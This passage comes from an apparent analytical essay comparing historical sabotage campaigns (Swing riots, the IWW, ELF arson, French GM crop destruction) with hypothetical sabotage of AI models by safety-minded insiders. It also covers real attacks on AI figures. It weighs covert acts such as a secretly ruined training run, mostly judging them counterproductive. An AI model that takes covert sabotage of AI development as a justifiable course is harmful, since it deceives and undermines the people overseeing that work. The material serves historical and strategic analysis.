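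This comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil. Parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines, and fewer riots in 1830–32, though they had been no more peaceful than other parishes before then. The machines were therefore a cause of the riots, unless the soil affected the riots in some other way.

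The size of the effect is less certain. The estimate based on soil is that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, which seems enormous when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably this high partly because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement for one. If the records were that incomplete everywhere, each actual machine would have led to about 0.7 more riots.

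In the half of parishes nearest a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. Caprettini and Voth suggest that labourers there could leave for other work instead of rioting. They treat this as tentative, because the soil method does not work well on smaller groups of parishes.

### Whether the riots slowed the machines

The Swing rioters may have delayed the adoption of farm machines by a generation, far longer than the saboteurs delayed anything at Vemork or Natanz. In *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised 2019), an earlier paper on the same riots, Voth and Caprettini examined newspaper advertisements from 1832 to 1853. A parish at an average distance from the nearest machine-breaking later adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines than a parish where rioters had broken one. It also had a third more inventors who registered patents in the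 ten years after the riots.

The 2020 article omits these results. They are weaker than the finding about what caused the riots because they rest on distance from the attacks, without the check that soil provided. They could also be misleading if farmers whose neighbours had lost machines bought their own and kept them out of the newspapers. But Horn, drawing on other historians, also concludes that threshing machines did not return to most of southern England in similar numbers for at least a generation.

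Farmers could give up the machines fairly cheaply. Labourers were still available to do the work, and if they were unemployed, the parish had to support them out of local taxes that farmers helped to pay. A company that gives up its next AI model has no such easy substitute.

The Luddites achieved less. Horn credits them with raising wages in Nottingham and keeping shearing frames out of Yorkshire in 1812, but neither gain lasted. Determined manufacturers could also move, as James Hargreaves did after crowds destroyed his spinning machines in the 1760s. He set up again in Nottinghamshire, which had its own history of attacks on machinery.

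Horn thinks British manufacturers kept mechanising because they trusted the state to protect them. In France, machine-breaking coincided with the revolution of 1789, and he argues that fear of the crowd discouraged manufacturers from mechanising. If he is right, the effect of breaking machines depended heavily on whether manufacturers expected the state to protect them.

### How the riots affected the 1831 election

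The Swing riots may have helped to pass the Great Reform Act of 1832, although most rioters wanted work and better wages, and few seem to have had any organised plan to change Parliament. The act gave seats to growing industrial cities and raised the share of the English population who could vote from 2–3% to 4–6%. The general election of spring 1831 was effectively a referendum on the bill, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

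*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. It compared the counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies, allowing for earlier support and for differences in population, occupations and local corruption. Each extra riot nearby raised that share by 0.47 percentage points.

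The reformers' average share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. By this estimate, the riots account for about five of those nearly fourteen points, or roughly two-fifths of the rise, although Aidt and Franck call it about half. Their other methods give larger effects. One uses the travelling distance from the Kent village where the riots began, because the unrest spread along the roads, and by that estimate the riots account for the whole rise.

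Several checks make it less likely that some other difference between the constituencies produced both the riots and the votes. The number of riots near a constituency did not predict how it voted in 1826 or 1830, before the unrest spread, or in 1835. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect in 1831, so voters seem to have reacted to what they saw for themselves and not to reports from elsewhere.

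Aidt and Franck think those voters were afraid. The French had overthrown their king in July 1830, and many propertied people worried that farm labourers might join forces with radicals in the towns. A limited reform could satisfy the middle classes and leave the radicals without allies. The labourers did not get the vote, and the party their riots had helped was in government when courts hanged and transported rioters.

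Aidt and Franck reached a more modest conclusion about an earlier stage of the Reform Bill in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a study of the vote of 22 March 1831, when the House of Commons approved the bill by 302 to 301. They found that violence in towns influenced members of Parliament but the rural riots did not, and that petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than fear of revolution. Some members also stood to gain from the new distribution of seats. Because the majority was a single vote, almost any of these influences could have decided the result.

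The two findings are compatible, because a member of Parliament who lived mainly in London or on a distant estate had less reason to fear a burning haystack than a voter who lived near it. The election was also only one of five points at which the bill could have failed. Aidt and Franck believe reform would have come eventually without the riots, though not in 1832.

A campaign can therefore fail to achieve its own aims and still affect politics by changing what other people will support. In 1831 those people had votes, and a government already committed to reform was offering them a moderate bill. Without that bill, their fear might have led only to more soldiers being sent. The rioters did not plan this, and the people they frightened chose the remedy. Anyone who hopes to repeat the effect would probably have as little control over what a frightened public asks for.

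### What the IWW meant by sabotage

The IWW, whose members were called Wobblies, organised loggers, miners, harvest workers and others whom the established craft unions mostly ignored. It wanted workers to eventually take control of industry from their employers. Its organisers used "sabotage" loosely. Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, one of the best known, defined it in a pamphlet as the deliberate withdrawal of workers' efficiency. Her definition included working slowly, following every rule to the letter and telling customers the truth about shoddy goods, but also spoiling the product. Other Wobblies wrote approvingly of disabling machinery.

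Because "sabotage" could mean either work-to-rule or damage, an IWW organiser could alarm an employer by talking of it and later explain that he had only meant slow work. The ambiguity also let the union's enemies assume that it meant damage, and the union could hardly accuse them of inventing the word when its own organisers used it.

Employers blamed IWW members for burnt crops and broken machines, but historians have found little proof. Eldridge Dowell, who published a history of the laws against the union in 1939, knew of no case in which a member was caught committing sabotage or convicted of it. Some members may have done damage without being caught, and working slowly would rarely have led to a trial. Still, if the union had carried out a large campaign of destruction, its many prosecutors would probably have found some of those responsible.

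Working slowly sometimes succeeded. In 1917 loggers in the Pacific Northwest went on strike for an eight-hour day and lost, so they returned to the camps and worked slowly instead. In March 1918 employers conceded the eight-hour day under pressure from the US Army, which needed timber for aircraft. As in England, the workers gained something after losing their original fight because a more powerful party wanted a settlement for its own reasons.

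### The campaign against the union

The IWW's first serious loss was political. In May 1912 the Socialist Party, which was close to the height of its electoral success, changed its constitution to expel members who advocated sabotage, crime or violence. The next year, party members voted to remove Bill Haywood, the IWW's most prominent leader, from the executive committee. Eugene Debs, the party's presidential candidate, had helped found the IWW but opposed sabotage.

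The ban was also part of an older quarrel about whether workers should rely on elections or strikes. But the talk of sabotage gave the party's moderates an argument for driving out their rivals, and it lost the union an ally it would soon need.

In March 1917 Idaho passed the first law against criminal syndicalism, which it defined as advocating "crime, sabotage, violence, or other unlawful methods of terrorism" to achieve industrial or political reform. About twenty states had similar laws by 1920. Under California's law of 1919, a person could go to prison for up to 14 years for belonging to an organisation that advocated such methods. The US Supreme Court upheld California's law in 1927, and the state repealed it in 1991.

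Federal agents raided IWW offices across the country in September 1917. In August 1918 a Chicago jury took less than an hour to convict about a hundred members, including Haywood, of conspiring to obstruct the war. The judge sentenced Haywood and several others to twenty years. Much of the evidence came from the union's own letters, newspapers and pamphlets, and prosecutors used what these said about sabotage. The union stopped distributing its sabotage pamphlets, and its leaders declared that they did not believe in destruction or violence, but prosecutors already had many copies of the pamphlets.

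#### War as a rival explanation

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, while the IWW was organising workers in copper and timber, which the war effort needed. The Russian Revolution later that year made radical unions look even more dangerous. Debs's case suggests that the war mattered more than sabotage in the prosecution of radicals. He had opposed sabotage for years, yet in 1918 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for an antiwar speech. Louise Olivereau, a stenographer in the IWW's Seattle office, also received ten years, for a leaflet that told young men about their legal rights to avoid conscription.

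The Australian case is similar. Police in Sydney arrested twelve Wobblies in September 1916, during a bitter referendum campaign over conscription. Their trial began in November, and the court sentenced them to up to fifteen years in prison, largely on the word of paid police informants. The federal government then suppressed the union.

But the war cannot explain everything. The Socialist Party's ban came five years before the United States entered it, Idaho passed its law a few weeks before, and California passed its law after the armistice. Most likely, talk of sabotage drove away the union's friends and gave legislators a crime to define, while the war made the punishment so sweeping. Without the war, the IWW might have remained unpopular and faced scattered prosecutions. It would probably still have suffered in 1917 if it had never published pamphlets on sabotage, but prosecutors would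 have had a weaker case and more people might have objected.

### Sympathy, grievance and fear of revolt

The English machine-breakers had more support from the people around them than the Wobblies did. Luddite bands relied on their neighbours' silence, and thousands of people joined in, including many whose jobs were safe. During the Swing riots, many farmers agreed to pay a minimum wage. When a court sentenced the Berkshire rioter William Winterbourne to death, the vicar of his village pleaded unsuccessfully for his life. Wobblies could be just as loyal to one another, but many of them moved from camp to camp and had no settled community to protect them. The leaders of the main American trade unions were also hostile to them.

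The grievances differed too. A threshing machine took winter work from labourers throughout a village, and anyone could see that the machine was the cause. Many American workers shared the IWW's complaints about low pay and filthy camps, but far fewer wanted to abolish private ownership of industry, and that aim could frighten moderates who sympathised with the loggers' complaints.

People in both countries feared a wider revolt, so that fear alone cannot explain why the English campaign helped reform and the American one brought mainly repression. In England the Whigs could offer frightened voters a measure that would calm the middle classes without giving anything to the rioters. Most American politicians saw no similar advantage in making concessions to the IWW. The Socialists might have presented its demands in a milder form, but they had broken with it and were themselves under attack.

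### Which conditions AI staff would meet

A well-paid AI engineer is in a very different position from a labourer who has lost his winter wages, because she can usually find another good job. Caprettini and Voth's results suggest that people with other job options are less likely to attack machines. This finding doesn't address whether revolt is justified, but it suggests that any sabotage at an AI company would probably be the work of one or two people, without the mass support that made the Swing riots so alarming.

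She would also find it harder to win sympathy. If her forecast is right, the danger threatens everyone, so her grievance is wider than the labourers' was. But she would have to convince the public of a forecast that many of her own colleagues reject, while the labourers didn't have to persuade anyone that they had lost their work. Even people who lose their jobs to AI may see her as more like the builder of a threshing machine than a labourer who lost work to one.

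A government may fear that sabotage by a few AI engineers will lose it a military or economic advantage, as American officials in 1917 feared losing copper and timber, but it will not expect them to start a revolution. OpenAI now works for the US military, so officials could treat sabotage of its models as an attack on national defence. Fear of losing an advantage gives a government a reason to guard AI projects more closely but little reason to slow them down.

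The remaining condition, that a moderate reform be ready for frightened people to support, is the one AI staff come closest to meeting. Congress already has a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and more than 1,300 AI workers signed the July 2026 letter requesting tools to slow development. If either gains support after a disaster, a secretly ruined training run will not have helped, because voters cannot react to sabotage they mistake for a technical fault. Open petitions also influenced the Commons vote of March 1831 more than fear did, which supports open letters more than sabotage.

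Public calls for sabotage carry a risk even if nobody acts on them. Like the IWW's pamphlets, the Poison Fountain project and the forum post urging OpenAI's staff to do bad work openly recommended harming an industry, and there is little evidence that any of them did harm. A legislature that panicked over such appeals might pass a law as loose as Idaho's, which could apply to people who had damaged nothing, such as a safety researcher who belonged to the wrong group or had once written in favour of slowing AI development.

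## Environmental sabotage in the United States and public support

American authorities prosecuted the Wobblies for recommending sabotage but could rarely prove that they had committed any. Radical environmentalists, by contrast, are known to have destroyed tens of millions of dollars' worth of property between the 1980s and the mid-2000s. Researchers have since studied how voters reacted. Their findings are relevant to AI sabotage because if an engineer who fears human extinction is exposed as a saboteur, people who share her fear but reject her methods may also lose public support.

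### From Earth First! to the Earth Liberation Front

The movement took its tactics partly from Edward Abbey's novel *The Monkey Wrench Gang* (1975), in which a group of misfits attack bulldozers and empty trains in the American southwest. Prospect's *The great schism in eco-activism* (2026) describes how the book helped inspire Earth First!, which activists founded in 1980 after losing patience with mainstream conservation. Its members disabled machinery to protect wilderness, and some spiked trees to deter loggers.

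The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), which became active in the United States in the 1990s, preferred arson. It copied its structure from the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), which began in Britain in 1976. Neither group had a central leadership. Anyone could claim an action for the ELF if they had taken "all necessary precautions against harming life" and the action caused economic damage to people profiting from the destruction of nature.

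The best-known target of the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) was Vail, a Colorado ski resort that was expanding into lynx habitat. On 19 October 1998 ELF members burned a mountaintop lodge and several ski lifts, causing about $12 million of damage. Vail rebuilt the lodge and opened the new slopes in January 2000. In early 2002 the FBI attributed more than 600 crimes since 1996, and over $43 million of damage, to the ELF and the Animal Liberation Front.

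The saboteurs mostly kept their promise not to harm life. *How Radical Environmental Sabotage Impacts US Elections* (Farrer and Klein, 2019) cites research finding that environmental sabotage had physically harmed nobody and that only 10% of incidents involved a threat of physical harm. In at least one possible exception, a saw in a California mill hit a spiked log and shattered in 1987, badly injuring a worker, though nobody proved who had spiked the tree.

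ELF members tried not to injure anyone, but they made other mistakes. In 2001 they burned a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because they believed a scientist there was genetically engineering poplars. He said he had been breeding them conventionally. The fire also destroyed work by colleagues who had nothing to do with poplars. An AI insider is less likely to misunderstand her target's purpose, but she could easily ruin the work of people she has no quarrel with.

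### Why the sabotage declined

Covert sabotage became rare in the United States just as climate change became more visible and destructive. Thomas Zeitzoff, a political scientist at American University in Washington, tries to explain this in *No Option But Sabotage* (2026). He draws on more than 110 interviews, three surveys and a database of 1,331 direct actions.

His main explanation is the government's response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI called ecoterrorism the country's leading domestic terrorist threat, under a definition that included violence against property. An investigation called Operation Backfire then broke up the group of ELF and ALF members responsible for Vail and many other fires. Chelsea Gerlach, who admitted taking part in the Vail attack, received nine years in prison. In 2001 an Oregon court gave Jeffrey Luers more than 22 years for burning three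 vehicles at a car dealership, which was later reduced to ten.

According to Zhang's review of *No Option But Sabotage* (2026), Zeitzoff thinks the damage to activists' relationships mattered more in the long run than the number of arrests. Informants, grand juries and surveillance destroyed the trust that small secret groups depend on. The survivors became more secretive, which protected them but also made them suspicious of one another. Zeitzoff also stresses the importance of the music venues, bookshops and forest camps where earlier saboteurs met. Without such places, people just as alarmed about the environment could fail to find anyone to act with.

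The timing fits this explanation only roughly. Prospect dates the sharp decline to after 2003, but Operation Backfire did not begin until 2004, and its first major arrests came in December 2005. Earlier prosecutions and the general fear of terrorism charges may have started the decline. In other counts, the decline comes after 2005, which would fit Backfire better. Covert acts are hard to count, and Zeitzoff acknowledges that his database probably misses many.

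Zeitzoff finds little sign that the saboteurs stopped because they came to believe in nonviolence. Many of his older interviewees miss the movement's radical wing. When a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, one veteran activist told Zeitzoff that the shooting was "great". Environmentalists have not carried out similar killings, but the remark suggests that not everyone who admired the ELF's arson accepted its rule against harming life.

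AI safety researchers also depend on trust, since they share unpublished results and concerns with one another. If a company traced a ruined training run to one of them, the others would have reason to be more guarded, even with colleagues who had never considered sabotage.

### The Green Party's vote after sabotage

A radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderates, and it can be positive or negative. During the American civil rights movement, militant groups and urban riots seem to have increased support and funding for moderate organisations. In Spain, violence by the Basque armed group ETA often reduced the vote for Batasuna, the party associated with the group.

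Farrer and Klein looked for either effect in American environmentalism, using US House elections from 1984 to 2012 and 154 incidents of sabotage from the Global Terrorism Database. Most were large arson attacks, and the ELF and ALF carried out about 80% of them. Farrer and Klein matched each incident to its congressional district and looked at how the Green Party, a small party with environmentalist roots, did there at the next election.

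Farrer and Klein expected sabotage to hurt the Greens in three ways. Voters might think that environmentalists did not respect democracy, that they lacked the patience to govern, or that the party's name now stood for something unpleasant. But Farrer and Klein thought voters might be more forgiving if environmentalists had already tried elections and failed, so they counted how many of the party's candidates for state offices, such as governor or state legislator, had lost over the previous five years.

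The Greens won no votes in about 95% of the 6,525 House races, often because they had no candidate. Farrer and Klein limited their main test to the 85 races in districts where a Green had run in the previous election and the boundaries had not changed. The table gives their predictions for an otherwise average district in which the Greens had previously won 2.5%.

| Green candidates for state office | Predicted vote without sabotage | Predicted vote after one incident | Difference |
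|---|---|---|---|
| All had won | 1.62% | −2.69% | −4.31 points |
| All had lost | 1.67% | 2.28% | +0.61 points |

Farrer and Klein conclude that voters punish the Greens for sabotage unless the party has a record of trying and losing. Where it has one, they treat the effect as zero, because the small predicted gain is well within the margin of error.

#### How far to trust the result

The predicted vote share of −2.69% is impossible. Farrer and Klein correctly explain that it comes from fitting a straight line to numbers close to zero, but this also makes the size of the predicted fall unreliable. That fall is larger than the 4.11% of the vote won by the most successful Green candidate in the 85 races.

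The estimate also probably depends on very few incidents. The House races in the study averaged about one incident per 42 races. At that rate, 85 races would include only two incidents, though the true number may be higher because saboteurs were most active in western states, where Greens often ran.

Farrer and Klein's measure of failure also complicates what the finding means. They recorded a 0% failure rate when the Greens had put up no candidates for state office, the same as if every candidate had won. Greens have hardly ever won state office, so most of the zeros must come from states where they had not run. The comparison is therefore mainly between states where Greens had run and lost and states where they had not run. In a later article for a London School of Economics blog, Farrer and Klein wrote that Greens who had never run also escaped the penalty, but the paper's method implies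 the opposite.

The study is also observational, meaning that the researchers did not choose where sabotage happened. Their earlier work had found that it was more common where Greens had run and lost, so the places with and without a penalty probably differed in other ways. Perhaps a party that keeps losing has only its most committed voters left, who stay whatever the ELF does. That would produce the same pattern even if no voter had considered whether sabotage was a last resort. Farrer and Klein say they cannot rule out such alternatives.

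They had far more data on the main parties, with over 2,100 races for each, and found no clear effect on either. Voters who saw sabotage as terrorism might have turned to the Republicans, whom Americans tend to trust more on security. If sabotage had made voters care more about the environment, the Democrats might have gained. The estimates are too imprecise to exclude a change of a point or two, but they show no sign of a swing like the one toward reform that followed the English riots of 1830 and 1831. Unlike those riots, the American attacks were a few fires at night, spread over decades, and they did not make voters fear a revolution.

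### Last resort as voters see it

If Farrer and Klein's interpretation is right, voters apply a cruder version of Rawls's last resort condition. Rawls asked whether further lawful appeals would be useless, while voters seem to ask whether the movement has visibly tried and failed. This is a reasonable shortcut, because voters can look up a movement's lost elections but cannot check a saboteur's opinion that the next petition would fail too.

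Environmental saboteurs have argued that sabotage was their last resort. In 1987 animal rights activists burned a veterinary laboratory under construction at the University of California, Davis. Peaceful protests organized by others had failed to stop the project, and the activists treated that failure as evidence that only arson was left.

The AI engineer would struggle to make the same case to the public. By December 2026, people worried about AI had won a safety law in California and two leading companies' backing for the July letter, and members of Congress had proposed several bills. Voters who hear that an engineer wrecked a model while this was happening will probably wonder why she didn't wait. She may have sent twenty memos that her managers ignored, but the public will not have seen them.

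The penalty might shrink if Congress kept rejecting safety bills for years. Even then, Farrer and Klein's results give an insider little reason to expect any gain from sabotage. In places where Green candidates had always lost, sabotage did not detectably hurt them, but it did not reliably win them votes either.

### What the experiments found

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing unlike districts, because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff report six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants read about either moderate protests or extreme ones, with tactics such as blocking highways and vandalising property.

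In all six experiments, extreme tactics reduced support for the movement. In five of them, the tactics also reduced support for its cause, largely regardless of participants' prior views on the issue. Participants tended to see the tactics as immoral and to feel they had little in common with the activists.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson and two of the same researchers, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. The moderate group behaved the same way in both cases, but seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

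These findings are compatible. A movement that uses extreme tactics loses support, but a separate group that avoids them may gain it. The moderates benefit only if people can tell the two groups apart, which is easy when an experimenter describes them side by side. If the Greens did lose votes after ELF fires, many voters may not have distinguished the party from the ELF.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar gain outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after November 2022, when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which makes it more likely that the protest caused the increase. But the survey had no comparison group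 of people who had missed the news, and a United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time.

Zhang cites two newer studies that suggest protest does not simply cause a backlash. Nylund, Thai and Hornsey (2025) found that extreme climate protests reduced support for the group responsible but made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found little evidence that Just Stop Oil had weakened support for Britain's policy of cutting net greenhouse gas emissions to zero.

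Much of the encouraging evidence for radicals comes from disruption, though, and the research on damage is less favourable.

| Research | Tactics | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farrer and Klein | Property damage, mostly arson | Greens lost votes, except where they had a record of losing |
| Feinberg and colleagues | Disruption and property damage | Support fell for the movement, and usually for its cause |
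| Simpson and colleagues | Radical tactics, including property damage and violence | Support rose for a separate moderate group |
| Ostarek and colleagues | A motorway disruption | Support rose for a separate moderate group |
| Berglund and colleagues | Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience, mainly disruption | Little sign of harm to climate policy |

Zeitzoff's surveys similarly found that Americans supported civil disobedience much more than arson or destructive attacks on infrastructure. The experiments give some support to Alexander Arridge's claim that militants can make moderates look reasonable, but only when the public sees the moderates as separate from the saboteurs.

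If someone discovers the engineer's sabotage, her colleagues on the safety team are the moderates who will need to distinguish themselves from her. That may be difficult, because they may have the same job titles, have signed the same letters and have written papers with her. Friends of the Earth could distinguish itself from Just Stop Oil more easily, because its staff had never been part of the team that protested on the motorway.

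### Two violent incidents in AI

Nobody is publicly known to have sabotaged an AI company's model out of fear of extinction, so there is no direct evidence of how the public would react. Two incidents in 2025 and 2026 show whether blame can spread through the movement after actual or threatened violence. Both involved danger to people, which most people judge much more harshly than property damage.

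#### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 to block the development of superhuman AI through nonviolent civil disobedience. They had belonged to Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development and rejects all lawbreaking. Holly Elmore, who leads its American branch, told Goldman that she threw them out over this disagreement (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). Stop AI's members then repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested several of them.

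In November 2025, according to Stop AI, Kirchner assaulted another member who had refused him access to the group's money, and renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. On 21 November its members found his home unlocked and empty and warned the major AI companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that day after callers told police that he had threatened to murder people there. He also missed a court hearing connected with the group's blockades. In April 2026 he was still missing, and there were no reports that he had attacked anyone at an AI company.

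Stop AI did almost everything a nonviolent group could to separate itself from Kirchner, but the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt still thought its rhetoric had helped produce the danger. In Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, she quotes Kirchner saying in 2024 that a criminal record would not matter if everyone was "going to be dead here pretty soon". She also quotes a 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that reasonable precautions against AGI developers would leave many of them with "a bullet put through their head". That post is hard to reconcile with Stop AI's later claim that it had always been committed to nonviolence, though the group says it also removed Reichstadter in 2025.

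#### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) alleges that he had come to kill Altman, tried to break the headquarters' glass doors and said he would burn down the building and kill anyone inside. He was allegedly carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors. Nobody was hurt.

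Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August.

His known links to organised groups were slight. He had joined Pause AI's public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Pause AI said that none explicitly called for violence, though Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reported that the group had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting when he heard that it would.

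Both groups condemned the attack, and so did the Future of Life Institute, which funds Pause AI. Pause AI said in a statement that everyone deserved to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones" (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, 2026). The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, found some online messages supporting the attacker, but far fewer than after the killing of Brian Thompson.

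### Who received the blame

Critics blamed the whole movement despite the disavowals. Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported the counterargument that AI executives have also warned that their technology could end in disaster. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticised incendiary rhetoric about AI without singling out one side.

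Weiss-Blatt argued more carefully than Krishnan. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocated violence, but that talk of imminent extinction could radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose. Futurism quoted a similar point about Kirchner from Émile Torres, a philosopher who has long criticised such talk. Torres said that a person can be committed to nonviolence and still have a mindset that inclines people to think "maybe any measure might be justifiable".

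This concern has some merit, because the engineer's arithmetic about eight billion lives can make almost any act look worthwhile. But many people believe that AI could destroy humanity, and hardly any of them have threatened anyone. A warning can also be true even if some listeners react badly to it. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it would be a poor way to protect people.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies extremism directed against technology, warned Goldman against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology violently. He thought ignoring the first kind could increase resentment. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, seems to have the most sensible position. He did not think it fair to blame the AI safety community, but said it should actively try to prevent radicalisation because people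 can mistake arguments about such high stakes for permission to do anything.

### Public opinion before and after

The polls do not show a collapse in public concern about AI after either incident. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of American adults who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Kirchner disappeared between the two surveys. Concern that AI might end the human race had already risen from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, according to YouGov (2025).

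Just before the attack on Altman's home, YouGov (2026) found that 75% of 1,099 American adults wanted more regulation of AI and 46% expected its effects on society to be negative. In May, about a month after the attack, another YouGov survey, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that 71% thought AI was developing too fast and 51% were pessimistic about its effects on society. The surveys asked different questions, so the rise from 46% to 51% may not reflect a change in opinion. Nothing in these surveys suggests that the attack made people less worried about AI.

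In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). So most voters may not have followed the argument over who was to blame.

These surveys measured opinions of AI, not of the people who warn against it. In Feinberg's experiments, support for the activists fell more reliably than support for their cause, so Pause AI could have lost goodwill while the public remained just as worried about AI. A survey that measured both opinions in the same people before and after an attack would be much more useful. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) had a suitable panel of 1,241 adults, whom it interviewed in February and March and again in June and July. Even with that panel, other news between the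 interviews could have changed people's minds.

Politicians do not seem to have abandoned the issue either. The attack may have damaged the movement's reputation, but senators from both parties were still willing to negotiate a safety bill when Jacob Coxon resigned five months later.

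## French crop destruction and Lemóniz: campaigns whose targets were stopped

American environmentalists burned a ski lodge at Vail, and its owners rebuilt it. Two European campaigns ended differently. In France, activists pulled up genetically modified (GM) crops for years, and in 2008 the government banned the main GM maize. In the Basque Country, the armed group ETA bombed a nuclear plant and murdered two of its engineers, and the plant never opened. These cases challenge the view that sabotage always fails, but they don't vindicate sabotage unless it caused the results.

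### Uprooting crops in the open

In June 1997 environmentalists and members of the Confédération paysanne, a left-wing farmers' union, destroyed a trial of Monsanto's GM rapeseed. For the next few years the campaign depended on a handful of union leaders, especially José Bové. By 2003 courts were sending them to prison, and other people had begun destroying crops in secret. That summer activists founded the Faucheurs volontaires, or "volunteer reapers", to spread the risk among ordinary citizens. About 7,000 people eventually signed up.

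*Protester par-delà l'illégalité* (Bernard de Raymond and Tétart, 2015) reports that members agreed to act as a group, in daylight, without violence or masks, and to face prosecution afterwards. *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities* (Doherty and Hayes, 2011) quotes one of 58 people who uprooted a maize trial at Poinville in August 2007 while police watched. The activists gave the officers a list of their names, and the speaker thought a couple of the officers had even helped.

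Members were sometimes less open than the rules required. Noisette (2005), in *FRANCE – Les fauchages de l'été*, counted seven destroyed plots that the group claimed that summer and six that nobody claimed. As police guarded more fields, members also stopped announcing their plans and sometimes worked at night, but they claimed the action soon afterwards. Even so, they met the publicity condition far better than a saboteur who never comes forward.

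### What happened to the field trials

The activists destroyed a large share of French trials. Kuntz (2014), in *The GMO case in France*, reports that 25 were destroyed in the summer of 2003. Doherty and Hayes say that about half of all trials were lost in each of the next four years. In its answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 5265*, the agriculture ministry put the losses at between a quarter and a half of trial plots each year from 2003. According to Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors GM crops, Monsanto said in 2008 that it had lost all its French trials.

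Research was already shrinking before the mass campaign began. Applications to test GM plants fell from more than 120 in 1997 to 60 in 1999 and 23 in 2001, according to Inf’OGM's *FRANCE – Baisse des demandes d’autorisation d’essais d’OGM* (2001). Earlier crop destruction may have put some applicants off, but European governments also stopped approving new GM crops in 1999, which left companies with less reason to test them.

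A comparison with Spain, where activists rarely attacked crops, suggests that conditions in France contributed to the decline in trials there. Inf'OGM's *FRANCE / ESPAGNE* (2007) lists 73 French trials and 167 Spanish ones between 2003 and April 2007. Inf'OGM later counted two trials in France and 218 in Spain from 2008 to 2012. The French seed company Limagrain warned in 2007 that it would give up GM research in France if the destruction continued, and then moved almost all its trials out of the European market.

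Sabotage was not the only difference between France and Spain, though. Germany also had far fewer attacks than France, yet its trials ended in 2017. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a political choice by a government opposed to GM crops. In Italy, hostile public debate led funders to withdraw their money. Trials in France might have ended without the Faucheurs, but probably later.

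### What the courts did

Bové served about six weeks in prison in 2003 for destroying GM rice in a greenhouse at CIRAD, a public research centre, before President Jacques Chirac pardoned him. Most convicted activists received fines or suspended sentences. Activists used their trials to publicise their cause. They admitted what they had done and called witnesses to talk about patents, farmers' rights and the risks of GM crops.

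Bernard de Raymond and Tétart found that judges were reluctant to punish even defendants they considered guilty. In December 2005 one court acquitted all the defendants. In May 2014 an appeal court acquitted 54 people who had destroyed a trial of GM vines, ruling that officials should never have authorised it. A year later, Bernard de Raymond and Tétart wrote that no acquittal had survived review by a higher court. The 2014 acquittal may therefore have been overturned too, although they had collected rulings only up to 2008.

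The French parliament toughened the law in 2008 by creating a specific offence of destroying GM crops, but *FRANCE – Bilan de l’AG des Faucheurs volontaires* (Noisette, 2008) reports that more than 400 activists met that July and resolved to continue. A sentence like the eight years Jessica Reznicek received for damaging the Dakota Access pipeline would have been extremely unlikely in these cases.

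### The cost to public research

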